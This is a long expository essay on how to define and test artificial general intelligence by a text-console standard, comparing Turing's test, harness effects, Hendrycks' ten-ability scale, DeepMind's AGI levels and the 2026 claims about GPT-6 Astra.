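# Can a text-only AI match a person at a text console? How to define and test the bar

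## Background: text as a test of general intelligence

A person sits at a text console, a screen and keyboard that let them only read and write text, including commands to a computer. An AI system in another room uses an identical console. Both receive the same long list of tasks: settle a disputed bill by email, find the mistake in a table of expenses, repair a broken program, plan a week of meals for someone with a nut allergy, explain a tax rule to a teenager. An examiner sees only the text each sends and the effects of their commands.

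Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI whose abilities are about as broad as a person's, though definitions differ on how broad and how good those abilities must be. One proposed bar for AGI, based on the scene above, is that the AI can make a reasonable attempt, through text alone, at almost any task that a person could attempt through a text console. An AI could meet this console bar and still do worse than the person on many of the listed tasks.

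People disagree about whether this is the right bar and whether any system has cleared it, just as they disagree about AGI in general. Helen Toner, who writes on AI policy, noted in 2026 that serious people had declared AGI achieved in April 2025, December 2025 and February 2026, while others still placed it a decade or more away. She attributes the disagreement to the vagueness of the term, a "fuzzy cloud" of a concept, and to the jagged abilities of current AI, which is far better than people at some tasks and worse at others. Such a system can meet one definition of AGI long before it meets another.

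### Why text

The use of text to test machine intelligence goes back to 1950, when the British mathematician Alan Turing, in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?" with a game. An interrogator questions a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead the interrogator and the woman tries to help. A machine then takes the man's place, and the test is whether the interrogator is wrong as often as before. Turing wanted the answers typed, ideally sent by teleprinter (a machine that transmits typed text over a wire), so that tone of voice would not help the interrogator.

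Turing's game also excluded looks and touch. He wrote that it draws "a fairly sharp line between the physical and the intellectual capacities" of a person. He saw little point in dressing a thinking machine in artificial flesh, and no more reason to penalise it for failing to shine in beauty competitions than to penalise a man for losing a race against an aeroplane. He thought that question and answer could cover almost any field of human endeavour, and his sample questions include poetry, addition and chess. He expected that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of a correct identification after five minutes, where guessing gives 50%. Erika Johnson of the University of California San Diego reports that in a 2025 test, judges took the language model GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time.

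The console bar keeps the text-only channel of Turing's imitation game, but the examiner can often ask for a practical demonstration. In Turing's game, players may brag about their strength or heroism, but the interrogator cannot ask them to demonstrate it. To test programming skill at a text console, the examiner can hand over a broken program, wait, and run whatever the other party returns, rather than ask whether they know how to program.

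The console bar also drops the requirement that the machine pass for a person. Turing took seriously the objection that his game is weighted against the machine. Slow and inaccurate arithmetic would immediately expose a man pretending to be a machine, and a machine might likewise do something that deserves to be called thinking but differs greatly from what people do. He answered that the objection doesn't matter if a machine can win the game anyway. The problem hardly arises under the console bar, since an AI isn't penalized for adding up the expenses in a millisecond.

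### Narrow and general AI

A narrow AI system does one kind of task. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, the standard example, beat the world champion Garry Kasparov but could do nothing else until people reprogrammed it. The term "artificial general intelligence" caught on in the late 1990s and early 2000s among computer scientists who felt that such projects had distracted their field from its original goal of broadly capable machines, according to the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* (2024).

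Breadth and level of ability are separate. George Musser (2026), in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, describes the pocket calculator as superhuman but narrow, and the first large language models as general but barely articulate. The console bar requires great breadth. The level of ability it requires on each task depends on what "reasonable" means.

Early descriptions of artificial general intelligence (AGI) included physical skills as well as mental ones. In 1970 the computer scientist Marvin Minsky predicted a machine that could read Shakespeare, tell a joke, grease a car and have a fight. The "coffee test", often attributed to Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, requires a machine to enter a stranger's home and make a pot of coffee. Robots continued to struggle with laundry and doorknobs, and common definitions of AGI dropped physical tasks. According to Mitchell in Scientific American,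 AGI came to mean mastery of cognitive tasks, and later whatever a person could do at a computer with an internet connection. A text console restricts this further by removing images and sound.

An old idea in the field suggests that text, though a narrow channel, can test the whole range of a mind's abilities. *Artificial Intelligence*, an encyclopedia article by the computer scientist Stuart Shapiro, revised from a 1991 version, calls an area of research "AI-complete" if solving it is equivalent to producing a generally intelligent program. The article lists language as one such area. People have expressed, or could express, virtually all human knowledge in language, and research on language understanding had shown that a program needs encyclopedic knowledge to understand what it reads. A program with the full competence of a native speaker would therefore have to be a complete intelligent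 system.

This argument has two limits. First, Shapiro also counts vision, learning and robotics as AI-complete, so on his account text is one of several routes to general intelligence and has no special status. Second, the term "AI-complete" makes the idea sound more rigorous than it is. Fanya Montalvo coined it by analogy with the NP-complete problems of computational complexity theory, where mathematicians have proved that a fast method for any one problem would yield a fast method for all the others. Nobody has proved anything similar for language and the rest of intelligence. Machine translation once appeared on lists of supposedly AI-complete tasks, and language models now translate routinely, so either those models are generally intelligent or translation at that level never needed general intelligence.

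In a modern version of the idea, Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, suggests to Musser that language is "AGI-complete". He reasons that predicting the next word of a passage takes grammar and considerable knowledge of the world, and that a system that has mastered this can take on an open-ended range of other tasks. Musser points out that this does not hold for people, who can lose the ability to speak or understand words through brain damage and still do mathematics, play chess and compose music. Agüera y Arcas replies that language models are built differently, with no clean separation between their linguistic and reasoning abilities.

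### Language models, agents and harnesses

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next in a passage. Given some text, it returns more text and then stops. On its own, it keeps no record of the exchange and cannot open a mailbox or run a command.

An agent can do those things. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines agents as systems that act, observe the effects and use that feedback to adapt what they do. It builds an agent by adding a harness to a language model. The harness is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and a way to act over many steps. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) cites the documentation of Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, which describes Claude Code as the harness and Claude as the model inside it.

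At its simplest, a harness is a loop that passes the task to the model, carries out the action the model's output calls for, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. For the disputed bill, the model might first write a command to search the mailbox for the supplier's name. The harness runs the search and gives the model the messages it finds. The model then drafts a letter, which the harness either sends or holds for a person's approval, depending on the permissions its developers or users have set. When the supplier's answer arrives two days later, the harness has to supply the earlier correspondence again, because the model has no memory of it.

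The same model can do much better or worse in a different harness, which matters for any test at a console. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) collects several cases. On 50 tasks from the programming test SWE-Bench Mobile, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 2% in one harness (one task) and 12% in another (six tasks). On the hard tasks of another test, CORE-Bench, GPT-4o solved 21.5% in a harness made for that test and 6.7% in a general-purpose one. The mobile comparison did not hold computing effort equal, so harness design may not explain the whole gap. Still, a claim that a model passed or failed is incomplete without the harness it ran in.

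"Text-only" also needs explaining, since few leading models are text-only any more. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) lists audio, images and video among the inputs alongside text. Gemini 4 Live, which Google released on 2 December 2026, also answers aloud, according to the software directory TrustList (*Gemini 4 Live*). OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra takes in text and images but returns only text, according to the specifications listed by the reseller CometAPI (*Sekilas tentang GPT-6 Astra*). The term "language model" has broadened too, and van Duijn and colleagues use it for systems that process images as well as for those that process only language. Turing's teleprinter kept the machine from being judged on things it lacked, such as a voice. The same restriction now excludes channels that many machines could use, so "text-only" describes a limit on the test more than a limit on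 the machine.

### The four parts of the console bar

Two people can watch the same AI work through the same list and disagree about whether it has cleared the bar, without either of them having misjudged the work. They may have set the bar differently. It has four adjustable parts:

- the set of tasks that count
- the reference person, meaning the human with whom the examiner compares the system, such as a typical adult, a well-educated adult or a specialist
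- the standard that a single attempt has to reach
- the share of tasks on which the AI has to reach it

**Example: the disputed bill**

An energy supplier bills a tenant £430 for a month in which the flat was empty. A meter reading in the tenant's mailbox shows that the correct amount is £150, so the tenant was overcharged by £280. The AI finds the reading and writes to the supplier, which refuses to change the bill because the bill was based on an estimate. The AI writes again, quotes the reading and its date, and accepts an offer of £200.

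Suppose the list has 100 tasks, all of which a person can do through text. The reference person is a typical adult. An attempt at the dispute counts as reasonable if the AI gets the facts right, asks for the right correction and answers the supplier's first refusal. To clear the bar, the AI must meet the standard on at least 95 tasks. It does so on exactly 95, including the dispute, so it passes.

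If the set of tasks expands to everything a person can do at a desk, including making phone calls, and this supplier only corrects bills after a call, then a text-only AI fails the dispute because it cannot make the call. Its total drops to 94 and it misses the bar, even though its abilities haven't changed.

Changing the reference person affects the result less directly. A specialist in billing disputes would probably know of a rule that limits charges based on estimates, and would cite it in the first letter. If the examiner takes the specialist's ordinary work as the measure of a reasonable attempt, a letter that omits the rule is no longer good enough, and the AI is back at 94. The choice of reference person also affects which tasks are on the list, because a specialist can make a start on problems that most adults wouldn't know how to begin.

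Most of the confusion is about the standard for one attempt, because "can do the task" may mean attempting it, succeeding at it or matching a person at it. Attempting, in the sense of the console bar, means doing work that reaches a stated minimum, and the AI's two letters reach it. Succeeding means achieving the goal. If the goal is to recover the whole £280, the AI fell £80 short. Matching means doing at least as well as the reference person on the same task under the same conditions. Judging that requires a human baseline, which is the measured scores of people on the same tasks. If typical adults in this position recover £150, the AI matched them without succeeding. If they usually recover the full amount, it did neither, though its attempt was still reasonable. An AI can also succeed without matching if the examiner scores the number of letters, for instance by winning the full refund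 after six letters when a person needs one.

The share of tasks the AI must complete to pass can change the verdict, even if its handling of the supplier dispute stays the same. With the same letters, the AI would fail if the test required 98 tasks out of 100. If the test required only 90, the AI would pass even if it had ignored the supplier.

Proposals about AGI often set some of these parts and leave others open. *AGI is Here* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, requires a system flexible enough to "meaningfully attempt most tasks a human can". This sets a low standard for each attempt and a share of more than half, but it does not specify which human. It also includes physical tasks, so the author has to explain why it doesn't matter that no current model can make a peanut butter sandwich. A commenter on the post set all four parts strictly, requiring a system to perform better than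 50 percent of human participants on every task that people do by operating a computer.

In a 2023 paper, researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a scale of AGI levels. *Do we already have AGI?* (Benjamin Todd, 2026) describes the scale's "expert AGI" level as the 90th percentile of people across "a wide range of non-physical tasks". Scientific American noted that the paper did not specify which tasks to use, how many make a system general, or how to establish the human skill level for comparison. Meredith Ringel Morris, the paper's lead author, told the magazine that finding the right tasks was still "an active area of research".

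## The view that attempting almost any task is enough

The case for a low bar rests on the word "general". On this view, an AI that can make a fair start on almost any task is no longer narrow, even if it makes mistakes. People who argue this way disagree about how well the AI has to do, and some require much more than an attempt.

### Five kinds of generality

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig, in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, made the case as early as 2023. Agüera y Arcas is the Google vice president who calls language "AGI-complete", and Peter Norvig is a computer scientist at Stanford. They were writing about models that are now long out of date, and they admitted that those models invented court cases and got simple sums wrong. They argued that the models were nevertheless general in five ways:

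- **Topics:** the models had learned from text on any subject that people write about online.
- **Tasks:** one model could answer questions, summarise, translate, tell stories, make decisions and call on other software.
- **Modalities:** some systems also handled images, audio and video, and a few controlled robots.
- **Languages:** the models could converse in dozens of languages, and could translate between two languages without having seen any translations from one to the other.
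- **Instructability:** a model could take on a new task from a description or a few examples, with no further training.

Modalities don't matter at a text console. Instructability matters most, because it lets a model work on tasks that nobody prepared it for.

**Example: sorting complaints**

The manager of a housing association invents a new way to sort tenants' emailed complaints. "Drip" means a problem that will get worse if nobody acts, "noise" means a dispute between neighbours, and "ghost" means a repair that the association recorded as finished but never did. No model can have trained on this scheme, because the manager has only just made it up. The manager types the three definitions into a console, pastes in a complaint about a leak that the records list as mended, and asks for a label. The model gives it two, "ghost" and "drip". With an older, narrow system, an engineer would first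 have had to label a batch of complaints by hand and train the system on them.

Researchers call this in-context learning. The model learns the task from the text it is given, and its internal settings don't change. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig think this separates general AI from narrow AI. In their view, a system trained on many tasks is still narrow, because it can only do tasks that its engineers thought of. In-context learning extends the range to any task that someone can describe.

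They concluded that the leading models "can perform competently at pretty much any information task" that people can do, as long as it can be posed and answered in ordinary language and the result can be scored. Their own list of flaws counts against this. A sum is an information task that is easy to pose and score, yet the models of 2023 often got sums wrong.

They also discussed a test proposed by the AI entrepreneur Mustafa Suleyman, in which an AI has to turn $100,000 into $1 million online. They thought that models could already do each step in principle, such as researching products, emailing a manufacturer and writing a sales listing, but could not yet reliably carry out the whole plan. An AI can therefore attempt every part of a task without being able to complete the whole.

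Their best argument for calling such models general anyway is that a machine can be general first and improve later, as computers did. ENIAC, a computer from 1945, was slow and unreliable by later standards, but people now regard it as the first general-purpose electronic computer because its users could program it in ways that earlier machines didn't allow.

Generality has an exact meaning for computers but not for language models, which weakens the analogy between them. Turing described a universal machine, which can carry out any computation that any other machine of its type can. Kenny Easwaran, commenting on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, doubts that Turing would have applied the same concept to intelligence. To find out how general a language model is, an examiner has to try it on many tasks and count how many it can do.

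### Minimum viable AGI

*AGI is Here*, the LessWrong post from February 2026, comes closest to saying that attempts are enough. Its author asked himself what he would have expected of AGI in 2018, before OpenAI released its early language model GPT-2. He listed four abilities:

- thinking, including new reasoning
- planning, including plans for actions that nobody has imagined before
- achieving goals, including goals that the system sets for itself along the way
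- enough flexibility to "meaningfully attempt most tasks a human can"

He thought it hard to deny that Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3, both released about two weeks earlier, had the first three. He thought only flexibility was debatable, and he blamed the models' trouble with physical tasks mostly on their harnesses.

He calls the result "minimum viable AGI", after "minimum viable product", the simplest version of a product worth releasing. These models lacked much of what people had expected AGI to include, such as continual learning, a full set of senses and a robot body. He thinks they were just general enough for people to start using the label.

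His evidence is mostly his own experience. He writes code with these models every day and could delegate more to them than he would expect to give a junior engineer. One commenter complained that the post gave no examples of the models thinking, planning or pursuing goals. Another said that coding is the area these systems were most designed for and that their competence drops sharply elsewhere.

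The author replied to criticism by saying that he was "not actually trying to make a rigorous argument about what counts as AGI". He suggested that people read the post as the judgement of someone who has followed the AGI debate for 25 years. The post is therefore useful testimony about programming, but it provides little evidence about the other tasks a person could attempt at a console.

Another comment raises a bigger problem for his view than the point about sandwiches. The commenter thought the models' real weakness was "navigating abstract domains with bad feedback loops", meaning work where it is hard to tell whether you are making progress. A person can do much of that work through text, so better robots wouldn't fix it.

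### Judging AI as people judge each other

Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) make a much fuller argument in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a commentary in Nature. The four work across philosophy, linguistics, computer science and data science. They start from a common informal definition, that a generally intelligent system can do "almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do".

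They first clear away requirements that they think don't belong. Johnson lists four:

- Perfection, because even experts have gaps in their own subjects.
- Mastery of every kind of task, because no individual has it.
- A human way of thinking, because the brain is only one possible design.
- Superintelligence, because people are generally intelligent without it.

Chen and colleagues treat several other common demands in the same way. They answer the objection that language models need far more examples than a child does by arguing that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who took a single year. Some also object that the models don't set their own goals. Chen and colleagues reply that the Oracle of Delphi, imagined as a source of accurate answers, would count as intelligent even though it spoke only when consulted. They also reject the demand that an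 intelligent system have a body.

They say general intelligence requires breadth, meaning abilities in several domains such as mathematics, language, science, practical reasoning and creative work. It also requires depth, which they define as strong performance in those domains, "not merely superficial engagement". They don't draw an exact line, and think any line would be arbitrary. They consider it enough to point to clear cases, such as people, who have general intelligence, and pocket calculators, which don't.

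Then they turn to the evidence. People can't look inside each other's heads, so they judge intelligence from conversation, behaviour and problem-solving. No single test settles it, but evidence builds up. Chen and colleagues sort the evidence into three levels:

1. **Turing-test level:** basic literacy and adequate conversation.
2. **Expert level:** gold-medal results at academic olympiads, PhD-level problem-solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning.
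3. **Superhuman level:** revolutionary scientific discoveries.

They judge that the leading models already reach the first two levels. They don't require the third, because hardly any people reach it. They add that we credit individual people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence than this.

The last step is an inference to the best explanation, which means accepting the hypothesis that best accounts for the evidence. Suppose a stranger over a text line solves an unfamiliar equation, explains a poem and finds the flaw in a travel plan. General intelligence explains all of this better than a separate trick for each task would. Chen and colleagues think that if this conclusion is fair about a stranger, it is also fair about a language model. The philosopher Edward Feser, in Catholic World Report's *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence* (2026), rejects this step because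 he thinks computers can only simulate intelligence. Others object that a big enough table of stored answers could produce the same text.

Even setting those objections aside, the fact that nobody can do everything excuses only failures that are common among people, such as being unable to read Sanskrit. An AI with uneven abilities may also fail at many things that nearly every adult can do.

The same exam result can also be weaker evidence of general ability in a model than in a person, as Agüera y Arcas and Norvig, who share the conclusion, pointed out in 2023. When a person passes a well-made law exam, we assume that they can handle related questions and tasks too. Developers often tune a model closely to the types of question in an exam, so we learn less from its pass about its other abilities. We can credit people with general intelligence on weak evidence because we already know a lot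 about which human abilities occur together. With a model, an examiner has to check more abilities individually.

Chen and colleagues claim more than the console bar requires. If models perform strongly across almost all cognitive tasks, they can make reasonable attempts at them. But someone who doubts the strong performance can still accept that models make reasonable attempts, so models could meet the console bar even if the Nature argument fails.

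### The claims about GPT-6 Astra

Company leaders took up the claim in September 2026. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and its president, Greg Brockman, ended a briefing for reporters with the words "Welcome to the AGI era." Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that Brockman said he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but left it to users to decide whether Astra qualified.

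He was vaguer before the announcement, in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*. He called AGI "almost this blurry thing" and said that Astra, the model before it or the one after it would cross most people's threshold. The closest he came to a criterion was a system that works as you would expect "a real AI" to and can learn from its users and adapt to their needs.

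Three days after the launch, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on X, "AGI has arrived." In the same post he promised 400,000 more of the company's processors, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026). TechSpot (2026) noted that he had already declared AGI once that year, citing the popularity of AI agents such as OpenClaw. Both men run companies that benefit if customers believe these claims.

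A commercial motive is a reason to ask for a test, though it doesn't make the claim false. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) found no definition, test or threshold in either statement. The society, which is linked to a research conference on AGI, therefore compared Astra's published results with tests that researchers had proposed. The results were uneven, with Astra scoring 97.6% on the hardest tier of the mathematics test FrontierMath but 41.4% on AutomationBench. On ARC-AGI-3, where an agent has to work out the rules of unfamiliar environments without instructions, it scored 62.7% in the standard harness and 99.9% in one that preserved its reasoning between steps. ARC Prize, which runs that test, warns that even a perfect score wouldn't prove AGI.

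The society also warned against combining the abilities of different systems. Around the same time, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to an open problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Independent experts had not yet examined it when the society wrote. According to OpenAI, a more capable internal model produced the proposed proof, and Astra only formalised and verified it. The console bar applies to one system at a time, so the other model's work can't count towards Astra's total.

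OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically ..." (quoted in Franzen, 2026, *'Welcome to the AGI era'*). That is a far stricter bar than attempting almost any task, and nothing in Brockman's remarks showed that Astra had met it. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that he would eat his hat if nobody found trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. He may well be right, but a few such failures wouldn't matter to someone who only requires a system to attempt almost any task.

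Much of the case for Astra also had little to do with text. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* that Brockman thought "computer use" could mark the start of the AGI era. Computer use means operating a computer as a person would, by looking at the screen and using the mouse and keyboard. An AI could be very good at this, but the skill would hardly show at a text console.

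### What breadth establishes

Today's language models do differ in kind from narrow AI such as IBM's Watson, which beat two champions at the quiz show Jeopardy! in 2011. *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012) points out that IBM couldn't simply have taught Watson to work in insurance or a call centre, because engineers would have had to reprogram much of it and people would have had to score a new set of data. The first requirement on the paper's list for AGI is that new tasks must not require reprogramming. A language model that sorts complaints under a scheme it has just read meets that requirement.

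A model that can sort complaints may not sort them as well as a person would. Suppose a manager gives the same 200 complaints to the model and a clerk, then checks their labels. If the clerk gets 190 right and the model gets 150, the model is clearly worse, even though it attempted every complaint without special training. If the model gets 198, it is better. The model can attempt the task in both cases, so the manager can't predict the result from that ability alone.

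Some tests do compare AI systems with people. AGI Society reports that on 96% of ARC-AGI-3 levels, Astra needed fewer actions than the median person in the human baseline. This is good evidence that Astra matches people on those puzzles, but showing that it matches them in general would take similar evidence on many other tasks.

### Have critics moved the goalposts?

A common reply is that critics raise the bar whenever AI clears it. *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, from the consultancy Forrester, makes this charge against the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who had dismissed Huang's announcement as having "no evidence and no definitions". Forrester agrees that Huang never defined AGI, but complains that Marcus helped develop one definition and then shifted to ten tasks from a bet, several of which look more like tests of superintelligence. Marcus made the bet with the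 AI policy researcher Miles Brundage, and under its terms success on eight of the ten tasks counts as strong evidence of generality.

Chen and colleagues similarly complain that AI industry leaders ask for perfect reliability, instant learning or revolutionary discoveries, which nobody expects of an ordinary person. The complaint is fair for demands like these, and some definitions of AGI have become stricter. Peter Voss, who helped to bring the term into use in the early 2000s, told Fortune (2025) that it originally meant an AI that could learn to "reliably perform any cognitive task that a competent human can". Later researchers raised the standard from a competent human to an expert in every task.

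But Voss's version and the best-known criterion from that period both required more than attempting tasks. In 2005 Nils Nilsson, an early leader of AI research, called for systems that could learn "any of the thousands of jobs that humans can perform". Adams and colleagues quoted this in 2012 and adopted it as a practical goal for AGI research. Critics who ask today whether an AI can learn and do a whole job are using a standard that long predates ChatGPT.

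Nilsson's standard, which he called the employment test, also changed. At first it required AI programs to perform the jobs that people ordinarily do, but the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *What is AGI?* (2013) notes that he later asked only for the potential to automate them. The Foresight Institute quotes his suggestion to measure progress by the fraction of jobs "acceptably performed by machines". This measure allows for partial success and doesn't demand excellence, but the machine still has to do the job. His lecture slides list desk jobs such as receptionist and financial examiner, but also housekeeping cleaner. Anyone using the employment test at a text console would have to drop a good part of it.

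The requirement to learn is harder to drop. Over the first few weeks, a new clerk at the housing association gets better at sorting complaints, remembers which contractor never turns up, and doesn't need the same definitions repeated every morning. A language model starts each exchange with nothing from earlier ones unless the harness supplies it. Adams and colleagues listed continual learning as a requirement in 2012, ten years before ChatGPT was released, so they could not have added it to exclude ChatGPT.

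Brockman told Stratechery that it is a detail whether an AI keeps its memories in the model itself or in written notes, and that notes had worked surprisingly well. If he is right, a model that keeps good notes might learn the clerk's job without being changed itself. To find out, an examiner would have to leave the AI in the job for a few weeks and see whether it improves. The examiner couldn't learn this from separate tasks that the AI starts afresh, however many it attempts.

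## The view that general intelligence means matching people across the board

Nearly every adult can do several things that language models have struggled with, such as learning on the job. Some researchers think a system must match people on all the main mental abilities, including learning, before it should be called AGI. On their view, an assistant that writes a flawless tenancy agreement but can't remember the tenant the next day is not AGI, however many other documents it can write.

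### Ten abilities of a well-educated adult

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed version of this view. It defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. Its 33 authors include the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and Gary Marcus, who criticized Jensen Huang's announcement.

To make this testable, they used the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which underlies most modern intelligence tests. Psychologists built the theory by giving people many tests and looking for groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well. It sorts narrow abilities, such as remembering a list of words, into a smaller number of broad ones.

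Hendrycks and colleagues score an AI on ten broad abilities, worth 10 points each, and define AGI as a total of 100. Each ability's points are divided among particular skills. Mathematics has two points each for arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability and calculus, with one point for rudimentary skill and two for proficiency. For one of the points in long-term memory storage, the AI is given a 3,000-word short story it has never seen. After 48 hours' worth of other activity, the examiner opens a new session and asks about the plot and the characters' motives.

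The table shows what two OpenAI models scored. Its last column is a calculation from the subtask weights, explained below.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) | Most a text-only system could score |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 | 8 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 | 6 |
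| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** | **62** |

GPT-5 has a jagged profile, with full marks for mathematics and none for storing new memories. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that developers can hide the low scores by feeding a model thousands of pages of earlier conversation to make up for its missing memory, or by letting it search the web for facts it would otherwise invent. They call these workarounds "capability contortions" and think they create an illusion of generality.

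The project's website lists scores for only these two models, so the 57% figure describes the AI of 2025. Some gaps have probably narrowed since. GPT-5 scored zero on adaptation, which means working out a hidden sorting rule from feedback and noticing when the rule changes. Hendrycks and colleagues relate this skill to ARC-AGI-3, the test of unfamiliar environments on which GPT-6 Astra later did well. We can't infer from that result whether Astra would remember a story two days later.

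### The same test through a text console

A system confined to text would lose points before it started. Visual and auditory processing would go entirely, at a cost of 20 points. The other abilities would lose another 18 between them:

- General knowledge loses 1 point, for popular culture, because the examiner shows faces and plays tunes.
- On-the-spot reasoning loses 2, for pattern puzzles drawn as pictures. The same kind of puzzle described in words stays in.
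- Working memory loses 8, for sounds, images, videos and links between the senses.
- Long-term memory storage loses 4, for linking names to faces or voices and for recalling films and diagrams.
- Long-term memory retrieval loses 2, for naming pictured objects and for sketching.
- Speed loses 1, for moving a mouse pointer.

That leaves 62 items. This count is high because some of them, such as the reaction-time tests, mix text with pictures or sounds. Removing those too would bring the count down to the mid-fifties.

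A well-educated adult at the same console couldn't score more than 62 either, so the definition works as a console test only if 62 becomes the full mark. GPT-4 could neither see nor hear in these tests, so it earned all 27 of its points through text, or 44% of the new maximum. GPT-5 earned about 45 through text, or 73%, assuming that its points for pattern puzzles and culture came from the text versions. It lost 6 points on storing memories, 6 on speed, 4 for inventing facts and 1 on adaptation.

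Rescaling also gives more weight to the subjects in which language models are strongest. In the text-only version, mathematics makes up 16% of the total, as does reading and writing, while working memory falls to 3%.

Even then, the score could mislead an examiner who wanted to know what the AI can do at a console. A model loses a speed point if it thinks for too long before typing "hello", but a tenant waiting for a letter to the energy supplier would hardly mind that delay. The tests of memory storage and invented facts must be taken without tools such as web search, while a person at a console can look things up. An AI could therefore miss these points and still handle the tasks. It could also earn most of the points and fail at the billing dispute, since no item requires it to complete a whole piece of work.

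### DeepMind's levels

Hendrycks and colleagues combine everything into one number. The Google DeepMind scale that Scientific American criticised for not naming its tasks keeps two measurements apart. In the paper usually known as *Levels of AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, define performance as how well a system does a task compared with people, and generality as the range of tasks on which it reaches a given standard. Above "no AI", they distinguish five levels of performance:

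| Level | Standard on a task |
|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person, or somewhat better |
| Competent | At least as good as the median skilled adult |
| Expert | At or above the 90th percentile of skilled adults |
| Exceptional (originally "virtuoso") | At or above the 99th percentile of skilled adults |
| Superhuman | Better than everyone |

A general system gets the rating it reaches on most cognitive tasks, though it may do better on some. Morris and colleagues leave out physical tasks but require what they call metacognitive ones, such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask for help.

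The two lowest levels compare an AI with different people. For translating Portuguese, "emerging" means doing at least as well as someone who doesn't know the language, and "competent" means doing at least as well as the median person who does. The gap between those levels is very large. It nearly disappears for following a conversation, because almost every adult can do that and there are few unskilled people to compare with.

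Morris and colleagues place Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's definition of AGI at the emerging level. They agree that generality is essential, but say that if a model can write code or do mathematics but isn't reliably correct, its generality isn't yet "sufficiently performant". They think "competent AGI" best fits most earlier definitions. Much of the disagreement about whether AGI has arrived is therefore about which of these two levels should be called AGI.

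In September 2023 they rated the leading chatbots as emerging. The chatbots were competent at short essays and simple code, but not at mathematics or factual accuracy. A revised version from September 2025 still lists competent AGI as "not yet achieved", and Todd cites it as evidence that current systems fall short. The revision is weak evidence for that, because its ratings cover the same chatbots and are still dated September 2023.

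*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) reports that systems of about 2024 still counted only as emerging on DeepMind's scale. The scale is much finer for performance than for breadth. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel objected that Morris and colleagues allow only two degrees of generality, narrow and general, and proposed five levels based on how many tasks a system masters and how varied those tasks are. On DeepMind's scale, a system that handles 60 out of 100 kinds of console task and one that handles 95 could both count as general, though only the second comes close to "almost any". DeepMind has since published another framework, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which criticizes existing measures for covering too little of human cognition and for weak comparisons with people.

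The choice of definition can decide whether a system counts as AGI before anyone tests it. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, took the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks, and checked it against several kinds of definition. The claim passed under a definition based on task performance but failed under DeepMind's levels and the definition from Hendrycks and colleagues. Aguilera Briones did all the scoring alone, using sources from 2024 and 2025, so the exercise illustrates the problem but doesn't measure how common it is. It does show how much depends on the word "many". A system with uneven abilities can do better than an adult on many tasks and still fall short on some of the main kinds.

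### Better than experts, worse than almost everyone

Todd looks at the low points. Early in 2026, when people on X were calling Claude Code and GPT-5.3 AGI, he agreed that the models were superhuman at some cognitive tasks and expert at coding jobs lasting several hours. He still said no, because they remained worse than almost all humans at other cognitive tasks. His examples included:

- managing anything that takes more than a couple of days, such as getting a contractor to decorate a bathroom
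- navigating websites and piloting a drone
- running a vending machine while someone tries to scam them
- learning from more than about a week of experience
- judging how confident to be in a statement
- finishing a Pokémon game

He gives a practical reason for setting the bar at the human level. AI with a narrower range than people remains a tool that makes them more productive. AI that can do almost everything a person can do could work independently, which would be more like adding workers to the economy. He worries that if people call today's models AGI, they will see that life goes on much as before and conclude that AGI was never a big deal. This is a good reason to keep a separate name for the more capable systems, but it doesn't determine which of the two should be called AGI.

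Some of his examples don't suit a text-console test. A person who could only read and write text would also struggle to fly a drone, for example. His Pokémon example was already too strong when he wrote it, because Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had finished Pokémon Blue in May 2025. However, the model's harness gave it map data as text, which a child would have to work out from the screen.

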